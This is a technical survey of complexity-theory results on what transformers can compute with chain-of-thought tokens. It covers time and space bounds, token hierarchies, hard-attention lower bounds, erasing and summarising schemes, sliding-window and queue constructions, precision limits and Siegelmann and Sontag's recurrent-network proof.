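Let CoT(t) stand for the problems that some transformer can solve with on the order of t tokens. TIME(t) and SPACE(s) are the problems that a Turing machine can solve in on the order of t steps or s cells. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n),

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), up to logarithmic factors,

where ⊆ means that every problem in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) restates their simulation of a Turing machine with one token per step. The two upper bounds have short proofs, and they hold without the special attention and layer norm that the simulation needs.

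The time bound comes from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine that keeps all the keys on one tape and all the values on another. For each token, the machine computes the query and scans both tapes. At each position it scores the query against the key, multiplies the value by the resulting weight and adds the product to a running total. With n input tokens and t generated ones, the machine makes n + t scans of at most n + t positions each. That is at most (n + t)² visits, which is on the order of n² + t². The numbers are short, so the work at each visit adds only a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 input tokens and 9,000 generated ones, the machine makes at most 100 million visits per attention head.

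The space bound uses a machine that stores only the generated tokens and recomputes everything else. One pass through the transformer is in TC0 and therefore in L, so the machine can compute the next token with on the order of log(n + t) cells. It then erases those cells, appends the token to its list and repeats. The list takes t cells, which gives t + log n in total. The written tokens are therefore the only memory a transformer gains from its chain of thought, apart from a logarithmic amount of scratch space. The machine saves memory by repeating a great deal of work, so it does not also meet the time bound.

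Merrill and Sabharwal argued in 2023 that nobody could lower the space bound by more than a factor of log t without a major advance in complexity theory. They relied on a 1977 theorem that t steps of a Turing machine can be simulated in t/log t cells. Ryan Williams made such an advance in 2025 by showing that about √(t log t) cells are enough, so it may be possible to lower the space bound further. Combining his theorem with the time bound of t² does not lower it, because the square root of t² is t.

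### From logarithmically many tokens to polynomially many

Different values of t in these formulas give the following ladder.

| Tokens | What they are enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | some problems in TC0 | TC0 |
| About log n | nothing that anyone has shown to need them | L, and by a later argument TC0 |
| About n | all regular languages, and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time | context-sensitive languages, and about n² steps |
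| Polynomial in n | all of P | P |

With logarithmically many tokens, the space bound is on the order of log n, so the transformer can solve only problems in L. It therefore cannot decide whether one node in a directed graph is reachable from another, unless L equals NL. This problem is among the hardest in NL, a class that contains L. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether logarithmically many tokens are enough to solve the hardest problems in L.

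Li and colleagues argue that writing a logarithmic number of tokens does not let a transformer solve problems outside TC0. A transformer that writes T tokens from a vocabulary of two can produce only 2^T different texts, or 1,024 if T is ten. A circuit can contain a separate copy of the transformer for each text. Every copy checks, in parallel, whether the transformer would have written its text, and the circuit outputs the answer from the one copy that passes. If T is a constant multiple of log n, the number of copies is polynomial in n and the depth is still constant, so the problem is in TC0. With n tokens, the circuit would need 2^n copies and the argument fails.

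About n tokens are enough for a transformer to recognise any regular language, meaning any set of texts that a finite automaton can recognise. The transformer writes the automaton's state after each input symbol, using the same kinds of lookup as in the simulation of a Turing machine. In the cups example, it writes the order of the cups after every rearrangement, so a linear chain solves a problem that, if TC0 differs from NC1, a transformer cannot solve without one. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses n + 1 tokens, the last of which states whether the input is in the language.

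The space bound limits such a transformer to about n cells, so it can recognise only context-sensitive languages, which are those that a nondeterministic Turing machine can recognise using only the cells that hold its input. The time bound means that a Turing machine could do the same work in about n² steps.

Transformers that write polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P, which include solving systems of linear equations. This follows from the lower and upper bounds together. A transformer can solve any problem that takes a Turing machine n^c steps by writing about n^c tokens, and a Turing machine can simulate any chain of n^c tokens in at most about n^(2c) steps (for c of at least 1), which is still polynomial. The problem of one-way roads needs at most about n² tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that fewer are enough. A polynomial number of tokens can still be very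 large. At n³ tokens, an input of 1,000 tokens requires a billion more.

### One token per logic gate

Li and colleagues related the number of tokens to the size of a circuit instead of the running time of a Turing machine. They proved that a transformer with a constant number of bits per number can evaluate any circuit of T gates, for T polynomial in the input length n, by writing on the order of T tokens, each giving the value of one gate.

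The position encoding stores the circuit's wiring. Each position's encoding holds the number of the current gate, the type of the next gate and the numbers of the two gates that feed into the next one. For example, suppose a circuit has two inputs, gate 3 computes "not input 1" and gate 4 computes "input 2 and gate 3". On the inputs 0 and 1, the transformer fetches the 0 and writes 1 for gate 3. It then fetches the 1 at position 2 and the 1 it has just written, and writes 1 for gate 4. Because every value becomes a token that later passes can fetch directly, a deep circuit is no harder to simulate than a shallow one with the same number of gates. The values are single bits, so low precision is enough, but the vectors need on the order of log n entries to hold the gate numbers.

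This theorem allows a different network for each input length, and no common procedure has to produce them. Such a collection can solve problems that no Turing machine can. For example, the network for length n could store whether the n-th Turing machine halts. The theorem therefore does not prove that one fixed network is Turing complete. It does show unconditionally that longer chains help. At constant precision, about n tokens are enough to compute parity, while a transformer limited to any constant multiple of log n tokens can compute only functions in AC0, which excludes parity.

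Wider networks can compute more per token. If the length of the vectors may grow polynomially with n, the network can evaluate an entire AC0 circuit per token at constant precision, or a TC0 circuit at logarithmic precision. Li and colleagues proved that, for any fixed k, such wide networks writing n^k tokens solve strictly more problems than networks that write as many tokens but whose vectors have on the order of log n entries.

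They also trained small transformers on several tasks, including combining a list of rearrangements of five items. Some networks learned to write out the intermediate results and reread them, as a chain of thought. Others received the same intermediate results as training labels but could not reread their own predictions. Comparing the two groups separates the benefit of extra training information from the benefit of extra computation. Without rereading, accuracy on the rearrangements was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than picking one of five items at random, while even shallow networks did well with a chain of thought. Parallel circuits can add numbers modulo 7, and shallow networks managed this task without rereading for lists of moderate length.

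### Which separations remain unproved

The claim that a transformer needs a chain of thought to follow the cups depends on TC0 ≠ NC1, which apparently had not been proved by early December 2026. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) calls the separation widely believed but unproven. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) identifies a central open problem: finding an explicit function that needs more than polynomially many gates in TC0 circuits. As of June, strong lower bounds were unknown even for threshold circuits of depth three.

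AI systems have since answered many old questions in complexity theory, so the June assessment could be out of date. Lance Fortnow's list of OpenAI's results up to 7 October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), has forty entries on theoretical computer science. One is a proof that random choices give no extra power to machines with logarithmic memory, but no title on the list mentions a separation of TC0 from NC1. In late November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, described proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Neither result would decide the question about the cups, because TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P.

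Context-free languages are sets of texts with nested structure, such as correctly matched brackets. A transformer with a linear chain, of about n tokens for a text of length n, can recognise all of them only if some method takes about n² steps. Leslie Valiant showed in 1975 how to recognise any of them in about the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices, which many researchers expected to be about n² steps. In another result that Aaronson described, OpenAI has now proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so Valiant's method takes about n^2.25 steps. A linear chain would need a faster method to recognise all context-free languages, and nobody has shown that one is impossible.

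Transformers with polynomial chains can solve some problems that transformers with linear chains or no chain cannot. A transformer of fixed size that writes at most about n tokens solves only problems that a Turing machine can solve in about n² steps, and some problems in P provably take more than n³ steps. This argument needs no unproved separation, so the conclusion holds even if TC0 equals P.

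### A slightly longer chain solves strictly more problems

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proved a much finer version of this conclusion. Let r(n) be a token budget of at least n that grows smoothly and is easy to compute. Then for every ε > 0, transformers with r(n)^(1+ε) tokens solve strictly more problems than transformers with r(n) tokens. For example, transformers with n^1.01 tokens can solve problems that transformers limited to any constant multiple of n tokens cannot.

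For Turing machines, the standard proof of such a theorem constructs a machine that runs every machine with a smaller budget and then gives the opposite answer. This requires an efficient universal machine. Le and colleagues see no clean counterpart of it for transformers, so they go back and forth between transformers and Turing machines:

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊆ CoT(t³) ⊆ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹).

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that TIME(t⁹) contains problems outside TIME(t³). So t⁹ tokens solve more problems than t. Le and colleagues rounded the time bound up to t³ for convenience. The Turing machine takes about t² steps to simulate t tokens, so the same reasoning also shows that t^2.01 tokens solve more problems than t, but it does not work for exponents of 2 or less.

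Padding, an old technique that makes inputs artificially longer, closes the gap. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that transformers can solve no more problems with n^1.5 tokens than with n. It takes any problem that a transformer can solve with n² tokens and adds stars to each input of length m until it has about m^(4/3) symbols. Ignoring constant factors, an input of 1,000 symbols grows to 10,000. The stars do not make the problem harder, so the transformer still needs only a million tokens. Since a million is 10,000^1.5, the assumption implies that some transformer, S, can solve the padded problem with about 10,000 tokens.

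A transformer can now solve the original problem with fewer tokens by writing the 9,000 missing stars itself and then continuing as S would. This takes about 19,000 tokens in total, which is less than 1,000^1.5, or about 31,600. Every problem solvable with n² tokens would therefore be solvable with n^1.5, and so, by the assumption, with n. Another round of padding raises the exponent from 2 to 3, and further rounds raise it to 5 and then 9, because each round doubles the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1. The result for 9 contradicts the separation of t from t⁹. Starting from an exponent of 1.01 leads to the same contradiction after ten rounds.

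Most of the technical work is making a transformer ignore the stars in its text and write the right number of them. Le and colleagues do this by putting the input length and the number of stars into the position encoding, which Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation does not need. The theorem is otherwise unconditional, but it shows only that some problem benefits from the extra tokens and does not identify a familiar one. Padding does not work for budgets below n, so that case remains open. It is also unknown whether a logarithmic increase in the budget helps.

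### Minimum lengths for named problems

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for familiar problems. It uses the strictest kind of hard attention, in which every head copies from a single position and never averages over ties. All the bounds below are unconditional within this model. They apply to the worst input of each length and omit constant factors.

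| Problem | Minimum number of tokens | Best known chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n, by writing the parity of each longer prefix |
| Product of two n-digit binary numbers | n, even for one middle digit | n log n for all digits, with a Fourier transform |
| Median of n numbers | n | n, by listing the lower half in order |
| Reachability in a directed graph with E edges and V points | E log V | E log V, by searching outwards from the start |

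A head copies from only one position, but which position it selects can depend on the whole input. So a single head can check whether n bits are all 1s without a chain of thought, by looking for a 0, even though every bit matters. The minimum number of tokens for parity therefore doesn't follow just from every bit mattering and a head copying from only one position.

The proof uses this to control where the heads attend. If a head attends to 0s, placing a 0 at the position it scores highest makes it attend there whatever the other bits are. Amiri and colleagues showed with a probabilistic argument that one can always fix a fraction of the input bits so that, before any tokens are written, each vector in the network depends on at most c of the remaining bits. The bound c depends on the number of layers, the number of heads and the alphabet, but not on n. For each token in the chain, fixing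 at most c more bits per head and layer then determines what the transformer writes. If the chain grows more slowly than n, some bits are still free once every token and the final answer have been determined. Flipping one of these bits would change the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer must be wrong on some input.

The result implies that a transformer of this kind can recognise a regular language without any chain of thought exactly when the language is in AC0. For every other regular language, it needs a chain of length proportional to n, so writing out each state of the automaton is optimal up to a constant factor.

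The model restricts attention, but it allows any position encoding, any feed-forward function and a separate network for each input length, as long as the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed. The minimum number of chain-of-thought tokens for parity depends on the restriction on attention. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer with less restricted attention can compute parity with no chain of thought.

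This minimum may still be a good guide to what transformers learn in training. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, two of the paper's authors, had shown earlier that when every input bit can change the answer, a transformer needs weights so finely tuned that small changes ruin its performance. A chain of thought greatly reduces this problem. Amiri and colleagues tested transformers on the parity of up to 500 bits, using chains that kept only every k-th intermediate result. The trained transformers succeeded only when k was at most about 3. Small transformers also learned to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits with the n log n chain, but without it they failed to generalise, mainly because of errors in the middle digits. The tests are consistent with a minimum proportional to n, but Amiri and colleagues leave open whether transformers with some other form of attention could learn much shorter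 chains for these problems.

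## Proofs about memory: how much text the model must keep in view

In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, the text grows by one token per step, and the transformer must keep all of it in view because it looks up the machine's earlier moves and writes from the whole run. The machine may need very little memory. For example, counting in binary from zero to a million takes more than a million steps but only about 20 tape cells, so the transformer would have to keep over a million tokens in view to track 20 digits. Later proofs reduce the text in view from about t tokens, where t is the number of steps, to about s, the number of cells the machine uses. These proofs differ in how many tokens the model generates and in what has to grow with the input.

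### Erasing finished work

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, add a deletion rule to the usual generation loop. For each piece of work, the model writes an opening marker, the working, a separator, the result and a closing marker. As soon as the closing marker appears, a simple program outside the network deletes the working, the separator and both markers, leaving the earlier text followed by the result. Pieces of work can be nested, like function calls in a computer program. A result can also open a new piece of work, which lets the model replace a hard question with an easier one.

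To simulate a Turing machine, the model writes one token per step as before, but occasionally also writes a summary with the tape contents, the head position and the state. The rule then deletes everything before the summary. Yang and colleagues have the model write a summary when the text has become more than twice as long as the summary would be. Writing one after every step would keep the text short but require writing about s tokens each time.

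For example, a machine might use 1,000 cells throughout a run of a million steps. After each summary of about 1,000 tokens, the model simulates about 1,000 steps and then writes the next summary. It generates about two million tokens and never has more than about 3,000 in view. If it wrote a summary after every step, it would generate about a billion tokens.

The same schedule works when the tape grows or shrinks. Let s₀ be the length of the input and sᵢ the length of summary i. Just before summary i, the text consists of the previous summary and the tokens for the new steps, and it is longer than 2sᵢ, so there are more than 2sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁ new steps. Adding this up over the whole run shows that the summaries' total length is less than t + s₀. The summaries therefore at most double the number of tokens, plus an extra s₀ tokens for the length of the input.

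For every Turing machine, a transformer of fixed size can follow this schedule while generating on the order of t tokens and keeping on the order of s in view. The proof uses hard attention and numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of s. The hardest part is making the network detect when a summary is due, because it has to compare the length of the text with the length of a summary it has not written yet. Yang and colleagues handle this by designing a small programming language whose programs translate into transformer layers.

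A transformer that can erase text can solve every problem in PSPACE while keeping only a polynomial amount of text in view. One of the hardest of these problems is deciding whether a logical formula with nested "for all" and "there is" clauses is true. An ordinary chain of thought of polynomial length can solve only problems in P. Erasing saves memory but not time, so the model may still have to generate exponentially many tokens to decide such a formula.

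Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers, with a window of 2,048 tokens, to imitate standard search algorithms. Erasing cut the longest text for nested formulas with ten variables from 151,661 tokens to 649. On the simpler task of deciding whether a ten-variable formula can be true at all, the models that erased their work were right every time, while those with ordinary chains were right half the time, no better than chance. Erasing also raised accuracy from 25 per cent to 97 per cent on Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out from clues who owns the fish in a row of five houses.

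The window caused much of this difference by cutting off ordinary chains that grew too long. Yang and colleagues ran a separate test without the window limit, on formulas with three to six variables. The models that erased their work still learned with less computation, because each new token had less text to attend to.

### Summaries in softmax transformers

Brösamle and Eckstein prove a similar result for their softmax transformers, which write positions in binary. The model works in segments, each of which starts with only the previous summary and ends with a new summary or the answer. A segment's length is proportional to the length of the summary it starts from, so the model keeps about s tokens in view, and the total number of tokens is on the order of t + n. The number of layers and the width now grow with the logarithm of the tape length rather than that of the running time. A small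 network is therefore enough for a machine that runs for a very long time on a short tape, although each network still has a maximum tape length.

They tested this on Sudoku. A six-layer network that had failed on long ordinary chains could learn the search procedure when it wrote a summary after every 512 tokens of working. They then trained a twelve-layer network only on puzzles whose full chains had at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96 per cent of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which takes between one and nine million tokens.

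The jump from thousands of tokens to millions is possible because the state of a Sudoku search takes up about the same space in every puzzle. A harder puzzle needs more segments, but each one resembles those in the training data. The result is not evidence that the same jump is possible on tasks that need more memory as they get harder.

### The context window as a queue

A model also needs no deletion rule or summaries if old tokens drop out of its window. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses a window of s tokens that moves forward one place with each new token. The window behaves like a queue, with the oldest token at the front and the newest at the back. A machine with a finite set of rules and a queue for memory is called a Post machine, and it can compute everything a Turing machine can.

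The queue holds the tape as a ring, starting with the cell under the head. To move right, the machine takes the symbol at the front and appends its replacement at the back, which leaves the next cell at the front. Moving left takes much longer, because almost every symbol on the tape has to go from the front to the back before the cell on the left reaches the front. With four cells and the input 011, the increment machine's third step moves right and takes one token. Its fourth step moves left, starting with blank, 0, 1, 1 in the queue. To reach the third cell, the machine has to send the blank, the 0 and a 1 to the back, which takes three tokens. In general, a left move takes about s tokens, so a run of t steps can take on the order of t · s tokens.

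The transformer that does this has one layer and one attention head. Each token records a tape symbol and a state. The position encoding gives the value 2 to the oldest token in a full window, 1 to the newest and 0 to all others. Hard attention picks the token with the highest value, so it copies the symbol from the oldest token. The state comes from the newest token, where the network is computing. The feed-forward network then looks up the rule for this symbol and state. Until the window is full, no token has the value 2, so attention returns the newest token and the network writes a padding symbol.

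The attention layer does not need more digits of precision as the window gets longer, so the number of parameters and the precision stay the same for every input and tape length. All the earlier simulations that use about t tokens for t steps need higher precision or a larger network as the run or the tape gets longer.

Li and Wang use this construction to determine exactly what a window of a given length is worth. Let WINDOW[s] be the set of problems that transformers with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can solve with a window of about s tokens and a chain of any length. SPACE[s] is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s cells. They prove that, whenever s is at least the input length n,

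WINDOW[s] = SPACE[s].

The proof has two directions.

- WINDOW[s] ⊆ SPACE[s]: a Turing machine stores the last s tokens on its tape. To find the next token, it carries out the transformer's calculation in a further stretch of about s cells. It then adds the new token, deletes the oldest one, clears its workspace and repeats.
- SPACE[s] ⊆ WINDOW[s]: a Post machine with a queue of length s reproduces the run of the Turing machine, and the one-layer transformer reproduces the Post machine, one token per step.

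The window limits what the model can reread, so the chain of thought can be as long as necessary without adding memory, unlike in the earlier bounds, where each generated token added some. Models with windows of polynomial length can again solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Ryan Williams's 2025 theorem also implies that a window of about √(t log t) tokens is enough for any problem that takes t steps, provided the window is at least as long as the input, n. For a trillion steps, that is about six million tokens, ignoring constant factors. But the model would have to generate an enormous number of tokens, because Williams's method saves memory by repeating work.

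### Several queues of different lengths

A slowdown by a factor of s makes the construction impractical, since a machine with a million cells could need a million tokens per step. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the slowdown by using many queues and keeping the cells near the head in the shortest ones.

The proof first splits each tape at the head into two stacks, one for the cells on the left and one for those on the right. When the head moves, one symbol passes from one stack to the other. Each stack consists of several levels of queues, whose lengths form a geometric series. With three levels and a tape of a million cells, the lengths would be about 100, 10,000 and a million. The top of the stack is always in the shortest queue, where any symbol can be reached within about 100 tokens. When a level is full, half its contents move to the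 next level, and when it is empty, it refills from that level.

Moving symbols to or from a long queue is slow but rarely necessary. With m levels, a transfer between levels i − 1 and i takes on the order of s^(i/m) tokens and happens only once in about s^((i−1)/m) steps. Spread over those steps, the cost is s^(1/m) tokens per step. Each level uses three queues, so a machine with k tapes needs 6km queues in all. The transformer needs one attention head for each queue. If K is the number of heads per layer multiplied by the number of layers, then m = K/(6k), and the run takes on the order of

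t · s^(6k/K) tokens.

Ignoring constant factors, simulating two tapes of a million cells takes about 1,000 tokens per step with K = 24, which gives two levels, and about 4 with K = 120, which gives ten. Li and Wang point out that large models have thousands of heads. With K = 6,000 and two tapes, a ratio of 2 between neighbouring levels is enough for tapes of up to 2^500 cells.

All the queues fit into one window because each queue loses one symbol and gains one at every step. The front of a queue of length 100 is therefore always 100 tokens back, so each head attends to one fixed distance, which could also reduce the computation attention needs. But each token has to record a symbol for every queue. Even with only two symbols, 120 queues give 2^120 combinations, far more than the number of entries in any real vocabulary. A practical version would have to spread each record over several tokens.

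The table compares the constructions for a run of t steps on s cells, leaving out constant factors and the length of the input.

| Construction | Tokens in view | Tokens generated | What grows with the run or the tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | t | t | precision, with log t |
| Yang and colleagues | s | t | precision, with log s |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | s | t | layers and width, with log s |
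| Li and Wang, one queue | s | t · s | the position encoding |
| Li and Wang, many queues | s | t · s^(6k/K) | the position encoding |

It is an open question whether a transformer with fixed parameters and precision can manage with s tokens in view and only t generated.

### One fixed model or a family of models

Qiao and colleagues prove that no single fixed-precision transformer can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought of any length. This theorem and the result in Li and Wang's first paper are both correct, despite the apparent conflict with that paper's title, because they keep different things fixed.

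Qiao and colleagues study transformers with rotary position encoding, which many current models use. This encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. The model's rotation speeds are the same for all inputs. If the model rounds every number to a fixed number of decimals, the angles eventually repeat. With two decimals, a full turn rounds to 6.28 radians and every speed is a multiple of 0.01, so the pattern repeats after at most 628 positions. With seven decimals, it repeats after at most about 63 million.

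The proof compares two long inputs that differ only in how many times a block repeats, such as two sums of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1. The longer sum has C extra copies of "+ 1", where C is the number of positions after which the angles repeat. The proof shows, layer by layer, that the network computes the same vector at the end of both inputs. If this is true for one layer, each extra position has the same vector and angle as a very large number of positions that both inputs share. There are two cases for the attention weight of an extra position.

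- If the exponential of its score rounds to zero, the extra position contributes nothing.
- If it does not round to zero, so many positions have the same exponential that their sum is too large for the number format. The softmax divides by this sum, and every weight becomes zero in both inputs.

Either way, the next layer also computes the same vector for both sums. The model therefore writes the same tokens after both, including the final answer. But the sums have different values, so the answer is wrong for at least one of them. The argument applies to any task in which each further repetition of some block changes the answer.

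The proof uses extremely long inputs. Even with only two decimals, it can require more than six million repetitions per layer. The theorem does not explain why real models make mistakes on much shorter sums.

Li and Wang's transformer avoids the problem because its position encoding depends on s. To read the front of the queue, attention must select the token exactly s − 1 places back, so the encoding gives the highest value to a different distance for each window length. A fixed rotary encoding with a fixed number of decimals has only finitely many codes, so it cannot pick out one distance when s is large enough. If s is fixed, Li and Wang's transformer cannot handle inputs that need more than s cells.

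Whether their result concerns one model or many therefore depends on whether the position encoding counts as part of the model. Cui and colleagues classify it as a result about a family of models. Li and Wang emphasise that one explicit formula gives the encoding for every length and that all other parameters stay the same. Their measure of a model's size counts only the parameters and leaves out the number s, which someone has to choose before the run begins and which takes about log s bits to write down.

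This is still much closer to a single general-purpose machine than to a family of unrelated networks. Only the length of the queue varies, so Li and Wang's formula, unlike the wiring in Li, Liu and colleagues' circuit construction, cannot encode answers that no Turing machine can compute. Choosing s is like deciding how much memory to install in a computer. By the strict definition, though, Li and Wang's transformer is not Turing complete, because s must be adjusted for longer inputs.

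### Long inputs at unlimited precision

Rounding is not the only obstacle. Qiao and colleagues also study softmax transformers with exact numbers and ask how much a single token can affect the output. Suppose a transformer has L layers, and two inputs of length n differ in one token that is not the last. The scores it gives to the possible next tokens can then differ by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

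where the constant C depends on the network but not on the input.

The bound follows from the way softmax divides its weight. Attention scores in a fixed network of this kind stay within fixed limits, so each position gets at most a constant multiple of 1/n of the weight. After the first layer, changing one token shifts the vector at position j by at most about 1/j. The second layer averages over these vectors. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows like ln n, so the shift at the end is about (ln n)/n. Each further layer adds another factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues show that the bound is the best possible up to a constant by constructing networks that reach it with attention spread evenly over all positions.

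For three layers and C = 1, the bound is about 0.05 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0002 at a million. But in many tasks, a single token can change the whole answer. For example, Qiao and colleagues end a long nested sum of zeros with either "+ 1" or "× 1", which makes the correct result 1 or 0, respectively.

Greedy decoding can pick the right token even if its score is only slightly higher than the others, so the theorem also requires the chosen token's score to exceed all others by a fixed margin at every step. On a long enough input, changing one symbol shifts the scores by less than this margin. At the first point where the chains for the two inputs should differ, the model therefore cannot favor one token by the full margin on the first input and a different token by the full margin on the second. This means that no fixed transformer of this kind can do arithmetic on inputs of every length while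 keeping a fixed margin. The condition is reasonable for models that sample their next token at random, because sampling often picks a wrong token when the right one has only a narrow lead.

For deep networks, the bound applies only to impractically long texts. The expression (ln n)^(L−1)/n rises until ln n reaches L − 1, then falls. With 96 layers, it starts to fall at about 10^41 tokens. The bound also assumes that attention scores cannot grow with the length of the text, so it does not cover Jiang and colleagues' softmax construction, which multiplies the scores by log n.

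Without the margin, Qiao and colleagues prove a weaker statement about training. They assume that training ends at a random point in a continuous space of weights and that the model may solve each problem in only a limited number of ways. Under these assumptions, the trained model has probability zero of handling arithmetic at every length. The proof looks at two entries in the output layer that help decide between two tokens. Each pair of similar inputs with different answers restricts the difference between these entries to a narrow interval. As the inputs get longer, the interval shrinks towards a single value, which a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The proof does not carry over to real models, because they store their weights with finitely many digits. It remains open whether a transformer of this kind with exact numbers can be Turing complete without these extra assumptions.

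### Memory outside the model

A fixed network can take part in unlimited computation if another program stores its text. Cui and colleagues consider a transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision, paired with a simple program that chooses which tokens enter the window at each step. The system's computational power depends heavily on this program.

| What the program does | What the system can compute |
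|---|---|
| replaces the contents of a full window with a short summary | at most what a finite automaton can |
| keeps the text in a queue, gives the model the oldest tokens, deletes one and appends the model's new token | what a Turing machine can with a tape about as long as the input |
| does the same, but lets the model append up to two tokens per step | everything a Turing machine can |
| lets the model read and write an unlimited memory | everything a Turing machine can |

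The queue in the second and third rows works like Li and Wang's, but it is stored outside the window, which needs to hold only two tokens. If each step removes one token and adds one, the queue never gets longer than the input, but it can grow without limit if each step adds two. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues proved these results about queues in 2024 for a general rule that reads two tokens, and Cui and colleagues showed that a transformer can carry out any such rule that writes one token.

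The first row describes what several coding assistants do when a conversation gets too long. Summaries work much better in the proofs by Yang, Srebro and colleagues and by Brösamle and Eckstein because the summary and the text in view can grow with the tape in those proofs. A summary in a fixed window has a maximum length, so it cannot hold an arbitrarily long tape.

Qiao and colleagues construct a Turing-complete agent, meaning a program that calls a model repeatedly and stores the results. Its memory holds the whole tape, with the current state written in at the position of the head. Each cycle carries out one step of the Turing machine:

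1. One transformer checks the memory for a symbol that marks the end of the run.
2. If the run is not over, a search tool cuts out the state and the symbols next to it.
3. A second transformer applies the transition rule to this short excerpt.
4. A replacement tool puts the result back into the memory.

A run of t steps takes at most t + 1 cycles. Both transformers have fixed size and precision for a given Turing machine, and a single transformer can do both jobs if a special symbol marks which job comes next. The tools are the same for every Turing machine and run in time proportional to the length of the memory.

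This does not conflict with the theorem about single transformers, because the first transformer reads the whole memory but only has to detect one symbol, and the second reads only a short excerpt. The tools find the right place on the tape, which a fixed-precision transformer cannot do at every length. Cui and colleagues warn that such results become trivial if the surrounding program is too powerful. A system that can run any Python program is Turing complete whatever the model does. Search and replace are much weaker tools, and the transformer still has to apply the machine's rules.

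Qiao and colleagues tested the idea with three models, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. In one condition, the model solved the whole expression in a single response. In the other, it chose an operator, calculated that one operation in a separate call, and had a tool write the result back into the expression. With 30 operators, the second method was ahead by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. On short expressions, it did no better and sometimes worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

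For GLM, accuracy over all lengths rose from about 73 per cent with a single response to about 83 per cent with the agent. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while failures to finish or to follow the required format rose from 11 to 90. The agent also had a much larger token budget, with up to 512 tokens in each call and about 60 calls for 30 operators, whereas a single response could have at most 1,024 tokens. At most 11 of GLM's single responses can have failed by running out of tokens, since these would count as failures to finish or to follow the format. Even so, the experiment does not separate the benefit of external memory from that of extra computation. Its expressions are also far too short to test the theorems about rounding and sensitivity.

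## Recurrent models: why writing more tokens is not enough for a fixed-size state

A chain of thought gives a recurrent model more computation steps but no more memory. The 1992 proof that recurrent networks are Turing complete avoids this limit by storing a Turing machine's whole tape in the digits of two numbers.

### A tape inside two numbers

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, studied networks whose units all update at once. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the units' previous values and any input, adds a constant, and applies a function σ that clips the result to between 0 and 1. All weights and values are exact fractions.

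With the base-4 code (a digit 3 for each 1 and a digit 1 for each 0), the value q of one unit can hold a stack of bits, which is a list where only the top entry is accessible. The top bit comes first, and an empty stack has the value 0. Four short formulas do everything a stack requires:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Push the bit b | q/4 + b/2 + 1/4 |
| Read the top bit | σ(4q − 2) |
| Pop the top bit b | 4q − 2b − 1 |
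| Test for an empty stack (0 if empty, 1 if not) | σ(4q) |

For example, a stack with a 1 above a 0 has the value 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Popping the 1 gives 4 · 13/16 − 3 = 1/4, which is the code for a stack holding a single 0.

In base 4, q is at least 3/4 if the top bit is 1, and at least 1/4 but less than 1/2 if it is 0. The gap between these ranges lets the network tell which bit is on top. In ordinary binary, a 1 above many 0s would have the value 1/2, and a 0 above many 1s would have a value just below 1/2. These values would get closer as the stack grew, so no unit with fixed weights could reliably tell them apart. An empty stack would also have the same value as a stack of 0s.

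Two stacks can represent a tape. Suppose the tape holds 0, 1, 1, 0 and the head is on the third cell. The first stack holds the cell under the head and everything to its right, which is a 1 above a 0, encoded as 13/16. The second holds the cells to the left, with the nearest on top, which is also a 1 above a 0 and so also 13/16. If the machine writes a 0 and moves right, the network pops the 1 from the first stack, leaving 1/4, and pushes the new 0 onto the second, which becomes 13/64 + 1/4 = 29/64.

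The network also has to choose between operations, depending on the machine's state and the bits it reads. Jordan Pollack, who had built an earlier network of this kind, conjectured that this required multiplying the values of units together. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that addition is enough. If c is 1 when the network should pop a stack and 0 when it should leave it alone, the update is

new q = σ( σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c) ).

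When c = 1, the first inner term pops the stack and the second is zero. When c = 0, σ turns the negative first term into zero, and the second leaves q unchanged.

The network needs four updates for each step of the Turing machine, plus time proportional to the input length to read the input. Siegelmann and Sontag conservatively estimated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine.

The number of units stays fixed, but each push makes a value two binary digits longer. A 16-digit value can hold eight bits of the stack, and a ninth push moves the bottom bit past the last digit. Siegelmann and Sontag noted that a network whose units can output only 0 or 1 is no more powerful than a finite automaton, so all the extra power comes from the unlimited digits.

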